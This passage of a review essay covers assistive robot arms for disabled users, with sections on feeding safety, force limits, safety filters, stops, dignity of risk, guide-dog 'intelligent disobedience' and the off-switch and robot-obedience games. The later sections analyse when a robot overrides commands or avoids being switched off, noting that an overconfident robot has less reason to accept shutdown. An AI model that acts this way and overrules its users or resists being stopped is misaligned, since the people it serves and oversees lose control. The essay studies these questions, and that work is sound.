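One of the six participants, who had a C1 injury, disliked going "step by step" and clearly wanted to give one command and leave the rest to the robot, apart from its speed. On this view, control over the choice of food and the pace of the meal matters much more than control over the fork's movement.

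Automatic help can also let users pay more attention to other people. Gupta and colleagues quote one of the two disabled users of the bite-timing system WAFFLE, who valued being able to "have a conversation and eat at the same time". But a few other participants preferred to open their mouths for each bite because that gave them a clear way to control the robot. Another had to keep watching because the system sometimes failed to notice chewing, so it freed less of their attention.

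Farhadi and colleagues write that studies "consistently" show shared control preserving the sense of agency and raising satisfaction compared with either manual or fully automatic control. The Pittsburgh studies, which tested a form of shared control with wheelchair users, did not show this pattern. Still, the case for more automation is stronger than the joystick's popularity suggests, because many of the people who preferred the joystick had fairly good use of their hands.

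How much a robot's autonomy helps depends on the activity. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) describes a man who wanted to use a mobile robot to play with his granddaughter for the first time. The girl had barely acknowledged him, but after he played with her through the robot in three sessions, they had a relationship. A robot that played with her automatically would not have helped, because he wanted to play with her himself, but he might well be happy to have a robot fetch the laundry by itself.

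### When the caregiver wants a different setting

Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues also report interviews and observations in people's homes. The participants wanted time alone without a caregiver, were wary of fully autonomous robots because the robots might fail, and wanted to be in control of the robot at all times. These wishes can conflict. A person who steers slowly and sometimes gets stuck may need someone nearby, so they might have to accept more automation to spend an afternoon alone.

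A caregiver may weigh this trade-off differently from the user. Suppose a user likes to steer the fork, but spills some food and takes an hour over lunch. The caregiver wants to switch the robot to automatic so that lunch takes twenty minutes. None of the studies of control described here tested how to settle such a disagreement.

Disability scholars distinguish between doing a task oneself and deciding that it be done, drawing on the independent living movement that disabled activists started in the United States around 1970. On this view, a person whose assistant dresses them is independent if they choose the clothes, the time and the assistant, and more so than someone who struggles into their own clothes for two hours because a professional considers it good for them.

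This means that a user who lets the robot handle the whole meal has not given up their independence, and that the user should decide the level of help. If the caregiver switches the robot to automatic against the user's wishes, the user has lost that decision, even if the robot makes the same movements the user would have commanded. Steering still matters, though, because many of the veterans in Portland had decided to do the task themselves.

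The caregiver has interests too, since the work takes their time and cleaning up is often their job. They can reasonably say that they have to leave at one o'clock, and the user may then choose the automatic mode for that day, which is different from the caregiver locking the setting.

Users need to be able to see the setting and change it through their own input channel for their decision to count. In the tuning study by Gopinath and colleagues, an operator made the changes participants asked for. At home, the operator would often be the caregiver, and users would have control only as long as the caregiver did as asked. Voice control alone may not be enough either, because some users' voices vary in strength from day to day.

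Users should also decide whether a person or a machine does a task, and they differ on this even for the most intimate care. In the 2025 Pittsburgh trial, one woman doubted that she would use the arm for such care, because someone might want another human being there "for emotional reasons". A man with a spinal cord injury said bowel care was by far the hardest task to find a caregiver for. He said he would try a machine for it, but he has no feeling there and would be scared of the gripper.

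## Preventing injury without overriding the user's choices

The man who was scared of the gripper had good reason to be, because he would not feel it pressing too hard and could not pull away if he did. Someone in his position depends on the robot's safeguards. But many safeguards slow the robot, stop it or change a command, so they can also take away control the user wants to keep.

### How these robots could hurt someone

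Contact with the face and mouth is the most obvious danger. A fork can hit the lips, gums or an eye if the camera system mislocates the mouth, or if a spasm throws the user's head towards it.

A bite can cause choking without any force if it is too big or arrives while the person is laughing. Food or drink can also enter the airway (aspiration) without anyone noticing. ALS and strokes often weaken swallowing, and people with ALS or a high spinal cord injury may not be able to cough hard enough to clear the airway.

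Hot drinks and soup can scald the mouth, or spill into the lap of someone who can't stand up or wipe it away. The gripper can drop a knife or a jar, and the arm itself can fall, as it did during one of the home meals with FEAST. The arm can also pinch a hand or leg against the wheelchair, table or bed.

Pressure on skin that has no feeling is easy to overlook because the contact may be gentle. A robot arm resting on the user's thigh could stay there for an hour without the user noticing. Prolonged pressure cuts off the blood supply and can cause a sore that takes months to heal.

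### What the injury data cover

None of the studies described so far was large enough to show how often these robots injure people. They mention only occasional incidents, such as the arm that touched a man's torso during the muscle-signal study. The 100 feeding attempts in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* produced no reported injuries, but 100 attempts are too few to rule out a true rate as high as 3 percent. At that rate, someone who eats 120 bites a day would be injured three or four times a day.

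The trials also avoided much of the danger. That study invited only people who had no difficulty eating the food, and an experimenter stood by with a stop button. Henry, who has trouble chewing and swallowing, tried the same system at home. The researchers had him sit upright and gave him yogurt to reduce the risk of aspiration. They suggest that future robots may need an alarm to call a caregiver. The precautions in the trials were sensible, but they make the results a poor guide to the risk of choking. The studies also give no figures for burns or for damage to numb skin.

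### Light arms and softer utensils

The energy of a moving arm is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 5-kilogram arm moving at 20 centimetres a second carries 0.1 joules, about as much as a small apple dropped from a height of 10 centimetres. Halving the arm's mass halves this energy, and halving its speed cuts the energy to a quarter.

Low weight helps less with pinching, because the motors can keep pushing after contact. The PR2, the household robot in the 2019 feeding study, is also far heavier than a wheelchair-mounted arm, so the researchers made its motors yield instead. Each joint pushed towards its target angle with a torque of

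$$\tau = K(\theta_d - \theta) - D\dot{\theta} + \tau_g$$

where $\theta_d - \theta$ is how far the joint still has to turn, $D$ damps the movement and $\tau_g$ holds up the arm's own weight. The researchers kept the stiffness $K$ low. At the stiffest joint it was 90 newton-metres per radian, so if someone's body held that joint 6 degrees short of its target, the motor would push with about 9 newton-metres. That is about 15 newtons (the weight of 1.5 kilograms) at a hand 60 centimetres away. Springs also supported the arms, to keep them from dropping quickly if the power failed.

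Even a weak push from the points of a fork can injure someone, so some researchers have redesigned the utensil. *Kiri-Spoon* replaces the bowl of the spoon with a soft plastic sheet full of parallel cuts. A small motor pulls the sheet so that it curls around the food, then relaxes it into a flat spoon at the mouth. Users found the rigid metal hoop around the edge of the early version uncomfortable, so the researchers replaced it with a thin, flexible wire in a soft coating.

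Four residents with disabilities then compared the new version with an ordinary spoon on the same feeding robot. They rated it almost as comfortable, and two of the four preferred it. Sixteen people without disabilities found it less comfortable than ordinary forks and spoons, but ten still preferred it, mostly because it held the food better. The tests measured comfort and how well the utensil picked up food. They did not measure injury, so the case that it prevents injury rests on its softness.

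Another approach is to let the utensil break. *Design of a Breakaway Utensil Attachment for Enhanced Safety in Robot-Assisted Feeding* (Chang, Yow and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3D-printed spoon holder with a weak slot. The holder was designed to snap at 65 newtons, a published limit for contact between a robot and a human face, but to survive 25 newtons, 2.5 times the force the researchers measured while scooping uncooked beans. They dropped weighted holders onto a force sensor from increasing heights until the holders broke.

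A slot 1 millimetre deep came closest to the target, but the evidence for it is thin. Two of the three holders broke at the critical height, and the sensor gave a usable peak only for the one that didn't, so the 65-newton figure comes from a single reading. As Chang and colleagues acknowledge, the true breaking force is slightly higher, which puts it above the limit. Holders with a deeper slot broke at 45 to 53 newtons, which would leave some margin. The design is also meant for sudden blows, not slow pressing, and after the holder breaks, the spoon may still be in the mouth of someone who can't take it out.

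Ordinary feeding involves much smaller forces. San, Ravichandram and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding with a Soft Head*, moved a simulated spoon in and out of a soft model head at different depths and angles. Going straight in to a depth of 7 centimetres and straight out gave the best result. The average force across the points of contact peaked at about 3 newtons on the way in. Their model head stayed still and had no tongue, and they have not yet checked the forces on people.

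If 3 newtons is roughly right, the spoon could press twenty times harder than it should before the holder broke. Between those two forces, the user depends on software for protection. The robot in *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022), for example, has a force sensor in its wrist and adjusts its movement to the forces it measures during each phase of the bite. Comfort and function can also conflict. Turning the spoon inside the mouth raised the forces in the simulation, but the PR2 researchers added a tilt because people had trouble getting all the food off a deep spoon.

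### Where the contact limits come from

The 65-newton limit comes from ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for factory robots that work next to people. As *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains, the specification treats any unintended contact as a hazard and allows no stress on the body beyond the point where pain begins. It gives limits for 29 places on the body.

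Pain was a practical choice of threshold because researchers can measure when it starts without harming anyone, whereas good data on when minor injuries start do not exist. *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), describes how a device pressed on volunteers, who pushed a button when it began to hurt. According to DGUV, the volunteers were 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66.

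These tests supplied the pressure limits, but Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, points out that most of the limits in the specification were provisional. The institute has since tested over 100 people, both by pressing on them and by striking them with a pendulum, and now offers the results as replacements.

The test method is poorly suited to people with severe motor disabilities. A person with no feeling in their legs would never press the button, so a limit based on pain has no clear meaning for their legs. Their skin may also be more fragile than a healthy volunteer's, and a brief test cannot show how much pressure it can take for an hour. The list of 29 places omits the inside of the mouth. The 65-newton limit for the face applies to slow clamping, and the specification gives no figure for blows to the face, which the breakaway holder is designed to handle. For now,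 a feeding robot should stay well below the published limits.

### Filters that change a command as little as possible

A speed limit slows every movement, including harmless ones. A safety filter instead checks each command and changes it only if it would break a rule. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, use a filter of this type for caregiving robots. Each rule is a function $h(x)$ of the current situation $x$, and the situation is safe when $h(x)$ is zero or more. To keep the robot 10 centimetres from a person, for example, $h$ is the distance between them minus 10. The filter then picks the movement $u$ closest to the command $u_{\text{cmd}}$ that satisfies

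$$\dot{h}(x, u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

Here $\dot{h}$ is how fast $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the robot may use up the remaining distance. Engineers call $h$ a control barrier function.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 2 per second and the user drives the hand towards someone at 12 centimetres a second while moving it sideways at 5 centimetres a second. At 20 centimetres from the person, $h$ is 10 centimetres and the approach speed limit is 20 centimetres a second, so the filter changes nothing. At 11 centimetres, $h$ is 1 centimetre, and the filter cuts the approach speed to 2 centimetres a second but doesn't change the sideways speed. At 10 centimetres, the hand can still move sideways past the person but can't get closer.

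Wu and colleagues divide the rules in two. The robot must never break a hard rule, such as keeping its distance from people. It may break a soft rule, such as not blocking the user's view of the television, when nothing else is possible. The filter minimises

$$\lVert u - u_{\text{cmd}} \rVert^2 + \sum_i s_i^2$$

where $s_i$ is how much leeway the robot takes on soft rule $i$. Hard rules get no leeway. The designers write the hard rules, and a language model proposes the soft ones from the task, the scene and what the user has said they prefer.

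Wu and colleagues tested the system in 130 simulated homes, 30 of which had equipment such as hospital beds and patient hoists. Bathing was the hardest task. A robot washing someone in bed followed all the rules 66 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent when the system ran without them and 74 percent when it had perfect information about the scene. The score also counts soft rules, so some violations may have been minor. The real-world tests covered only feeding and food preparation, with five people aged 20 to 26 in each scenario.

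The filter's guarantee holds only if the robot locates the user's body correctly. If the camera places an arm 5 centimetres from where it is, the filter will protect the wrong place. Dressing would be especially difficult, since the sleeve hides the arm. A rule to stay 10 centimetres from the user would make feeding impossible. For the bite itself, when the user is most exposed and the filter does the least, Wu and colleagues switch to a controller that responds to force, with an emergency stop if the force gets too high.

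In shared control, blending can also turn two safe commands into an unsafe one, as with the vase. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies its filter after the blending. In simulation, contacts with obstacles were shorter and shallower than they were with a method that only penalised getting close. The filter did not eliminate contacts, partly because the software corrects the arm in small steps. It also made the movement jerkier, which would be unwelcome near a face.

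Ten people then used a virtual arm to put cubes in a basket, with and without assistance. Some preferred having neither assistance nor the filter, and others preferred having both. Assistance without the filter tended to cause more collisions. With so few people these are only tendencies, but the split in preferences resembles the one among wheelchair users in Pittsburgh.

A filter can also advise the user instead of intervening. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (Zhang and Tron, 2026) describes a system that calculates the safe command for a drone but does not send it. Instead, the control stick pushes against the operator's hand in proportion to the difference between the safe command and the operator's own, and the operator can push through. Operators can also replay a recording and mark a few moments when they wanted a stronger or weaker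 push, and the software then adjusts when and how hard it pushes. Someone with weak hands might not be able to feel or resist the stick, but a light or a sound could give the same warning. This approach loses the filter's guarantee, because the robot does what the operator commands.

### Noticing that something has gone wrong

Anomaly detection looks for anything unusual, whereas filters guard against dangers that someone has written a rule for. *Towards Assistive Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2016) describes an early version for the PR2. It used a statistical model, trained on normal runs, of how sensor readings change as the robot scoops and delivers yogurt. During a new run, the model estimated how far the movement had progressed and how likely the readings were. A second program used these estimates to decide whether to stop the robot.

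To test the new detector, researchers asked five non-disabled people to cause trouble on purpose by pushing the arm, making loud noises or refusing to open their mouths. The detector distinguished these runs from normal ones better than earlier versions did. Its sensitivity could be raised to catch more anomalies, but this also caused more false alarms.

By the 2019 study, the monitor used cameras, microphones, touch-sensitive sleeves, and force and motor sensors, and could sort problems into 12 types. When it detected one, the robot stopped and moved its arm back to where the movement had started, keeping the spoon level. But for the tests with eight people with disabilities, the researchers turned down the monitor's sensitivity to avoid false alarms. They also switched off the arm's automatic response to touch so that a false reading from the sleeve would not change the arm's path.

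Both decisions were reasonable with an experimenter holding a stop button, but they mean that the 99 successes in 100 attempts are no evidence that the monitor protects people. Participants rated how safe they felt with the robot at 4.5 out of 5 even though its monitor was less alert than usual, so feeling safe isn't good evidence either.

### A stop the user can trigger

The PR2 had a physical button that cut power to the motors, but many users could not reach or press one. So during each movement, the on-screen stop button grew to fill the browser window, and a click anywhere in it stopped the robot. This is a good design for someone who points imprecisely, though it also makes accidental stops more likely, and one occurred. One participant with numb fingers had trouble with the touchscreen, and several people clicked repeatedly because they could not feel whether a press had registered.

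A stop also takes time. If the arm moves at 20 centimetres a second and the user needs one second to react and press, the arm travels 20 centimetres before it stops. A user who had to wait three seconds for a scanning menu to reach "stop" would almost always be too late. For single-switch users, any press while the robot is moving should therefore mean stop. If stopping takes one second and the fork is 5 centimetres from the mouth, the fork must be moving at less than 5 centimetres a second to stop before it gets there.

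The stop must also work in an emergency, when the user may be unable to say "stop" clearly because of a spoon in their mouth, or unable to say it at all because they are choking. Designers also have to decide what the robot does once the stop is triggered, since freezing could leave a fork between the user's teeth and pulling back could hurt someone who has just bitten down on it. The home version of *WAFFLE* ignored chewing and head movements over the last few centimetres, which shows why a deliberate stop needs to be separate from cues the robot may disregard.

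### Why most stops would be needless

Testers of the PR2's early detector caused problems so often that 39 of the 92 feeding runs analyzed were abnormal. Danger should be far rarer at a real meal, so any given alarm would be more likely to be false.

Suppose that one bite in 1,000 is hazardous, and that a detector catches 95 percent of hazardous bites but also wrongly stops 5 percent of safe ones. In 100,000 bites:

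| | Robot stops | Robot continues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous bites | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe bites | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

About 98 percent of the stops (4,995 of 5,090) are needless. Someone who ate three meals a day of 40 bites each would have six needless stops a day and one useful stop every eight or nine days. Switching the detector off would be a natural response, but they would then face a hazardous bite about every eight days instead of every five or six months.

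These rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones, but any rare hazard produces the same pattern. For even half of the stops to be useful, the detector could wrongly stop only about one safe bite in 1,050. A less disruptive response would be worthwhile even with more false alarms. The robot could slow down or wait a second and check again, and pull back only if the reading persisted.

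### What an interrupted meal is worth

Designers still have to choose how suspicious the robot should be before it stops. Let $p$ be the probability that the current bite is hazardous, given the sensor readings. Let $H$ be the harm if the robot continues with a hazardous bite, and $C$ the cost of a needless stop. If stopping always prevents the harm, the robot should stop when $pH$ is greater than $(1 - p)C$, which means when

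$$p > \frac{C}{C + H}$$

In the example, the probability that a bite is hazardous after an alarm is 95 in 5,090, or 1.9 percent.

| The hazard is as bad as | Stop when $p$ is above | Stop after this alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 needless stops | 10% | No |
| 99 needless stops | 1% | Yes |
| 999 needless stops | 0.1% | Yes |

Stopping for the alarm benefits a person only if they consider the possible injury worse than about 53 interrupted bites. Someone who thinks a bumped lip is as bad as 20 interrupted bites would be better off if the robot ignored the alarm. If the hazard is choking, almost anyone would want the robot to stop.

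Better sensors can improve the estimate of $p$, but weighing $H$ against $C$ is a value judgement. A designer who sets a single threshold at the factory makes that judgement for every user. Leaving $C$ out is also a choice. In the example, a designer who treated the hazard as worse than about 19,000 needless stops would have the robot stop even when the detector found nothing wrong, so it would never feed anyone.

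### Dignity of risk

Disability advocates have long argued about who should make such judgements. Robert Perske, an American who worked with people with intellectual disabilities, popularised the phrase "dignity of risk" in 1972. He argued that ordinary life involves risk, and that protecting someone from all of it also takes away their chances to learn, choose and be treated as an adult. The independent living movement made a similar case for people with physical disabilities.

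Doctors may advise a man with ALS to eat only puréed food, and he may decide that he would rather risk choking on toast. Speech therapists in Britain call this "eating and drinking with acknowledged risks" and have guidance for it. They explain the danger, look for ways to reduce it, and help the person eat what they have chosen. A robot that refused to serve him toast would give him less freedom than a good therapist does.

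Critics worry that appeals to the user's choice can excuse neglect. An understaffed care provider, or a manufacturer that left out a sensor, could describe the resulting danger as something the user chose. Care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on each other, raises a deeper objection. Annemarie Mol, a Dutch philosopher who studied diabetes clinics, argued that offering patients a choice can mean leaving them alone with its consequences. For example, a woman whose caregiver comes only twice a day might choose a risky feeding robot mostly because her other options are bad.

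Care ethics does not favour overprotection either, since good care requires paying attention to what the person wants. The objection is best read as an argument for giving people support and better options, and should not be used to take the decision away from them. In the example, that means improving the robot and the caregiver's hours while still letting the woman decide.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, requires governments to recognise that disabled people have the same legal capacity as everyone else. Any safeguards on how they exercise it must be proportionate and respect their "rights, will and preferences". In 2014, the committee that monitors the convention said that this includes respecting their right to take risks and make mistakes. But Article 16 also requires governments to protect disabled people from abuse. The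 convention binds governments and sets no rules for robots, but a safety setting that a competent adult can never change is hard to reconcile with it.

### Which risks are the user's to accept

Canal and colleagues, who drew up the taxonomy of preferences, held that users should not be able to change the safety level. That seems too strict for risks that users understand and that fall mainly on them. Many people drink coffee hot enough to burn, and a wheelchair user should be able to ask for it too. The woman who needed FEAST's spoon closer than its 7-centimetre limit should have had a similar choice. A better design would let her change the limit herself, after a plain explanation and a slow trial run, and change it back whenever she liked.

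A user cannot accept a risk on someone else's behalf. A robot that carries a knife or a pan of soup can hurt a caregiver, a guest or a child, who may not know what it is about to do. In one test by Wu and colleagues, another diner reached across the table while the robot was feeding someone, and the robot backed away. The user should not be able to turn off this response, even if it delays every bite.

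Other risks are impossible to understand in advance. A user can picture a spilled drink, but not a camera fault that gives the robot the wrong position for their mouth once in ten thousand bites. Without injury data, the manufacturer can't tell them how likely it is either. Damage to skin that has no feeling is another such risk, because the user gets no warning that would let them change their mind. A consent form doesn't make these risks acceptable, so the manufacturer is responsible for reducing them.

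The filter's hard and soft rules do not quite fit these distinctions, because it treats every safety rule as fixed and lets the software relax every preference. The user, but not the software or the caregiver, should be able to override some safety limits, such as how hot the coffee may be or how close the spoon may come. Even the user should not be able to override the rest, so the robot will sometimes have to refuse a command.

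## What service animals teach about delegation and refusal

People with disabilities have delegated tasks to trained animals for decades, and guide dogs for blind people also refuse some commands. Dogs that help people with motor disabilities have a different job, which is to open doors, turn on lights and fetch things their handlers cannot reach, according to *Rejections in an non-purpose bred assistance dog population*.

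### A robot that copied a service dog

In 2008, Hai Nguyen and Charlie Kemp of the Georgia Institute of Technology tried to build a robot that could do the work of a service dog. *Robotic Technology Inspired by Service Dogs* (2008) describes how they studied a golden retriever named Betty with her trainers at Georgia Canines for Independence. A handler gives Betty a command and gestures towards where she should carry it out. The trainers tie a towel to each drawer or door handle so that she can pull it with her mouth.

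Their robot, El-E, used the same system. MIT Technology Review's *Robot Mimics a Canine Helper* (2009) reports that the user shone a laser pointer at a towel and gave a spoken command, such as "tug it" or "tug it down". El-E then gripped the towel and pulled. The robot reproduced ten of the tasks the charity teaches its dogs, including opening a microwave and delivering an object.

The robot took the action from the word and the location from the light. A glance at a cup could mean several things, but pairing it with one of a few verbs makes it much less ambiguous. A small, fixed vocabulary is also easier to recognise than free speech, and a user who cannot speak could choose the verb with a switch.

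The towels also made the robot's job easier. A member of Kemp's lab explained on Hizook, a robotics site, that the robot no longer had to recognise every type of door handle because it could open everything by pulling on cloth. The printed tags in the Pittsburgh kitchen trials served a similar purpose. But someone has to prepare the home, and the robot is much less useful anywhere else.

The lab made an ear-mounted laser pointer for people who could not hold one. Eight patients from an ALS clinic tried the ear-mounted pointer, a hand-held pointer, and a touchscreen to direct the robot, El-E, to pick up objects from the floor. The patients practiced with each device for less than ten minutes, and El-E succeeded in 94.8 percent of 134 trials.

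### What became of the helper monkeys

The laser pointer came from earlier work with capuchin monkeys, whose hands let them do more than dogs can. The monkeys could turn pages, help with a drink, scratch an itch or reposition a paralysed arm. Envisioning Access' *Our Legacy* tells the history of the Boston charity that trained them, which was founded in 1979 as Helping Hands. The charity matched each monkey with a person, trained the two together in the home and supported them for as long as the placement lasted.

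Providing service monkeys was expensive and slow. The Muscular Dystrophy Association puts the cost of training, placing and supporting one monkey at $40,000. According to Envisioning Access' *Monkey Living Center*, the monkeys helped a little over 200 people in just over 40 years, or about five new people a year.

Helping Hands stopped placing monkeys in 2021. In its announcement, the charity said that technology could now do far more for people than a monkey could. It also gave legal reasons: the Americans with Disabilities Act recognises only dogs and miniature horses as service animals, most states ban primates from homes, and a federal ruling had ended their travel by air. The charity, since renamed Envisioning Access, now explores robotic arms and other technology, according to its GreatNonprofits page.

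### Training the pair

A trained dog still has to learn how its owner communicates. For *Assistance dogs provide a useful behavioral model to enrich communicative skills* (2013), Gácsi, Szakadát and Miklósi filmed 32 people in Hungary, half of them wheelchair users, as their dogs carried a basket to a marked spot ten metres away. Every pair made eye contact before the dog picked up the basket. Twenty-eight owners pointed at the basket by hand. The other four, some of whom could not move their arms, pointed with their heads, which their dogs understood.

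Wheelchair users who had worked with their dogs for less than a year needed the most time and instructions to get the basket put down in the right place. Experienced dogs more often walked ahead of their owners, apparently working out the destination from the direction the owner set off in. This is useful because it is hard for a wheelchair user to look back at a helper behind them.

Gácsi and colleagues then gave 19 of the dogs an impossible task by secretly removing the basket. The dogs searched for about a minute and a half of the two minutes allowed. All but one looked at their owner, after 32 seconds on average, and about a quarter brought something else. In a questionnaire, 40 owners rated how much different reactions from the dog would ease their disappointment when it failed. Trying hard got a median of 5 out of 5, looking at the owner got 4, and doing nothing got 1.

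The researchers suggest that robots should behave similarly when they fail, for instance by looking back and forth between the user and the object. Looking to the user for help is a good idea, but appearing to try hard is more questionable. A dog that keeps searching might find the basket, but a robot that keeps searching after it has detected that the cup is missing would only be hiding this from the user. It would do better to tell the user that the cup is missing.

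### Testing before placement

Most dogs that start training never become assistance dogs. *Decoding the path to success* (Hilby and McCue, 2026) analysed records from six organisations in the United States and Canada. Trainers there score dogs at up to three stages on a standard checklist of 52 items, such as distraction and reactions to stress. Of 1,760 dogs with a clear outcome, 678 (39 percent) were successful. The paper gives 47.5 percent, which does not match its counts. The organisations released 812 for their behaviour and 270 for medical reasons. Success rates ranged from 35.7 to 71.1 percent among the organisations, probably in part because they train dogs for different jobs.

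Some dogs also fail after they qualify. In Britain, about 70 percent of qualified guide dogs work until retirement, according to *A New Metric for Quantifying the Relative Impact of Risk Factors*. The charity withdraws about 16 percent because of behaviour and 14 percent because of health. Someone offered a guide dog can therefore find out how many dogs fail, and when, but none of the robots described so far came with comparable figures.

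### How a guide dog refuses

The Seeing Eye, an American guide dog school, coined the term "intelligent disobedience" for a dog's refusal to obey a dangerous command. *Cocreating guide dog partnerships*, a history of the school in the 1930s, contrasts this with the training of protection dogs, which had to be completely subservient. The school believed that a guide dog would obey and disobey at the right times only if it was emotionally attached to its handler.

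Trainers first teach the dog to obey. They then stage hazards and reward the dog for stopping. For example, a trainer tells the dog to go forward while a colleague drives a car across its path. The dog also learns to refuse at drop-offs and at obstacles the handler would hit.

In *She’s a dog at the end of the day*, a study of guide dog owners' views, owners most often praised their dogs' behaviour in traffic. One owner twice told her dog to go forward, and it refused because a car was about to turn. But some dogs were unpredictable near traffic, which their owners attributed to fear, distraction or being close to home.

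A dog may also stop for no good reason, so handlers need a way to insist. *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) explains that the usual command for a stopped dog is "hop up", which the dog learns to obey unless moving would be dangerous. A handler who still thinks the dog is wrong can let go of the harness and check the way with a cane.

### The handler chooses the route

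Guide dogs make few of the larger decisions. Hwang, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robotic Companions*, interviewed and observed 23 handlers and five trainers to find out what a robot guide dog should do. The handlers said that they choose the route and the dog gets them round nearby obstacles. Donghyun Kim, one of the researchers, says in Disabled World's *Robot Guide Dogs* (2024) that the team had expected to build something like a self-driving car, which would take the user to any destination they named.

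Handlers give more freedom to a dog they trust, and a dog that has learned a regular route may eventually follow it without being told. Kim concludes that a robot should be neither fully passive nor fully autonomous, since full autonomy makes handlers feel unsafe.

A handler can fail to notice the guide dog's part of the work. A trainer quoted in *System Configuration and Navigation of a Guide Dog Robot* (2022) said that someone could have a guide dog for ten years before learning of an obstacle, because the dog "just fluidly goes around". Most handlers would presumably be happy with this. But a wheelchair user watching a robot arm would see every detour, and might reasonably want to know why the arm had left the path they were steering.

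### What a robot needs before it can refuse

Mirsky and Stone set out five things a robot must be able to do before it can disobey intelligently. Suppose a user tells a robot to bring a pan of soup from the stove.

1. **Global objectives:** the robot has standing aims, such as keeping the user safe.
2. **Local objectives:** it works out what the user wants now, which is lunch.
3. **Plan recognition:** it works out how the user expects to get it, which is from this pan, carried to the wheelchair.
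4. **Consistency check:** it detects that the plan conflicts with an aim, because the pan has no lid and the route crosses a rug.
5. **Mediation:** it looks for a way out, such as serving the soup in a covered mug, and refuses only if it finds none.

By this standard, a wheelchair that simply will not drive into a wall is not disobeying intelligently, because it does not consider what its user is trying to do. The same is true of most speed limits and automatic stops on assistive robots. Mirsky and Stone also propose measuring how many conflicts a robot resolves without disobeying, so a robot would score higher for offering the mug.

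Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, adds a scale that relates the kind of disobedience to how much a machine may do by itself.

| Level | What the machine may do | What disobedience means |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Follow a fixed routine | Nothing deliberate, though a fault can look like disobedience |
| L1 | Support the person's actions | Stepping in with help or corrections unasked |
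| L2 | Do well-defined parts of a task alone | Ignoring a command, like a dog that will not cross the road |
| L3 | Work alone in some conditions | Taking control for a while, like a dog that pulls its handler away from an obstacle |
| L4 | Work alone within limits, subject to human override | Breaking a limit, such as speeding with a sick passenger |
| L5 | Work alone in all conditions | Rejecting its whole mission |

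Mirsky assigns L2 to a wheelchair that blends its driver's steering with its own. Shared control of a robot arm would belong there too, so many of the arms in earlier sections constantly disobey their users slightly. The arm that pulled towards a notepad while its user steered for the drawer is an example, although its disobedience was not intelligent.

The paper also proposes limits: the machine and the person should have the same aims, designers should clearly define where the machine may act alone, and human designers should keep ultimate control. The last condition makes sense for a surgical robot, but for a robot that feeds someone at home, it leaves out the person being fed, who has the best claim to that control.

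### The off-switch game

The assistance game described earlier has an offshoot that deals with when a robot should let a person stop it. In the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed, a robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the person, but does not know $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and give the person the chance to stop it. The advantage of waiting for the person's decision is

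$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead. If the person always decides correctly, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A robot that wants what the person wants then has a reason to leave its off switch alone, because a press tells it that the action was a mistake.

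The result changes if people make errors. Suppose a feeding robot is about to bring the next spoonful, worth 10 if the user is ready and −20 if they are still swallowing.

| Expected value | Robot is 80% sure the user is ready | Robot is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the spoon without asking | 4.0 | 9.7 |
| Ask a user who never errs | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| Ask a user whose answer is wrong 10% of the time | 6.8 | 8.9 |

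A robot that is 80 percent sure what its user wants should ask, even if the user sometimes makes mistakes. If it is 99 percent sure, it does better by its own calculation not to ask that user. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the same point more generally: a robot that is too certain of what an irrational person wants has less reason to let that person switch it off.

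But the robot may be overconfident. If it is 99 percent sure that users are ready when they are ready only 80 percent of the time, it skips the question and scores 4.0 on average, instead of the 6.8 it would get by asking. With this user, skipping the question scores higher only if the robot is right more than about 95 percent of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. They add that the argument "clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability", whose reasoning is not in question. But their formula does not distinguish the two cases by itself. It counts a spasm that presses the switch as an error, just like a bad decision, so a robot could start overruling a sensible adult because their hand shakes. The better remedy is to make the person's input more reliable, for instance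 by asking three times and taking the majority answer.

### When overriding a person pays

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that can decide whether to follow a person's orders. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person values, then does whatever scores best on that estimate. After forty requests to move the spoon slowly, for example, it might treat a single "fast" as a mistake.

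The best robot of this kind provably never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better if the person sometimes gives the wrong order, because one that always obeys repeats all the person's mistakes. The more mistakes someone makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it needs to learn what they want.

The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is right. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than one that always obeys. For example, a robot whose model contained only speed and success would treat the Portland veterans' choice of the joystick as an error. Including features that turn out not to matter is safer, because the robot becomes more obedient and still does better than one that always obeys.

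Milli and colleagues also found that a robot that picks the preferences that best explain its orders should nearly always follow its first order, because some set of preferences will usually explain it. If the robot would refuse that order, this is a sign that its model is probably missing something. The researchers advise erring on the side of obedience until the models improve. This suits people with severe motor disabilities especially well, since they can give few orders and some will be misread.

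### A paralysed user can usually see the hazard

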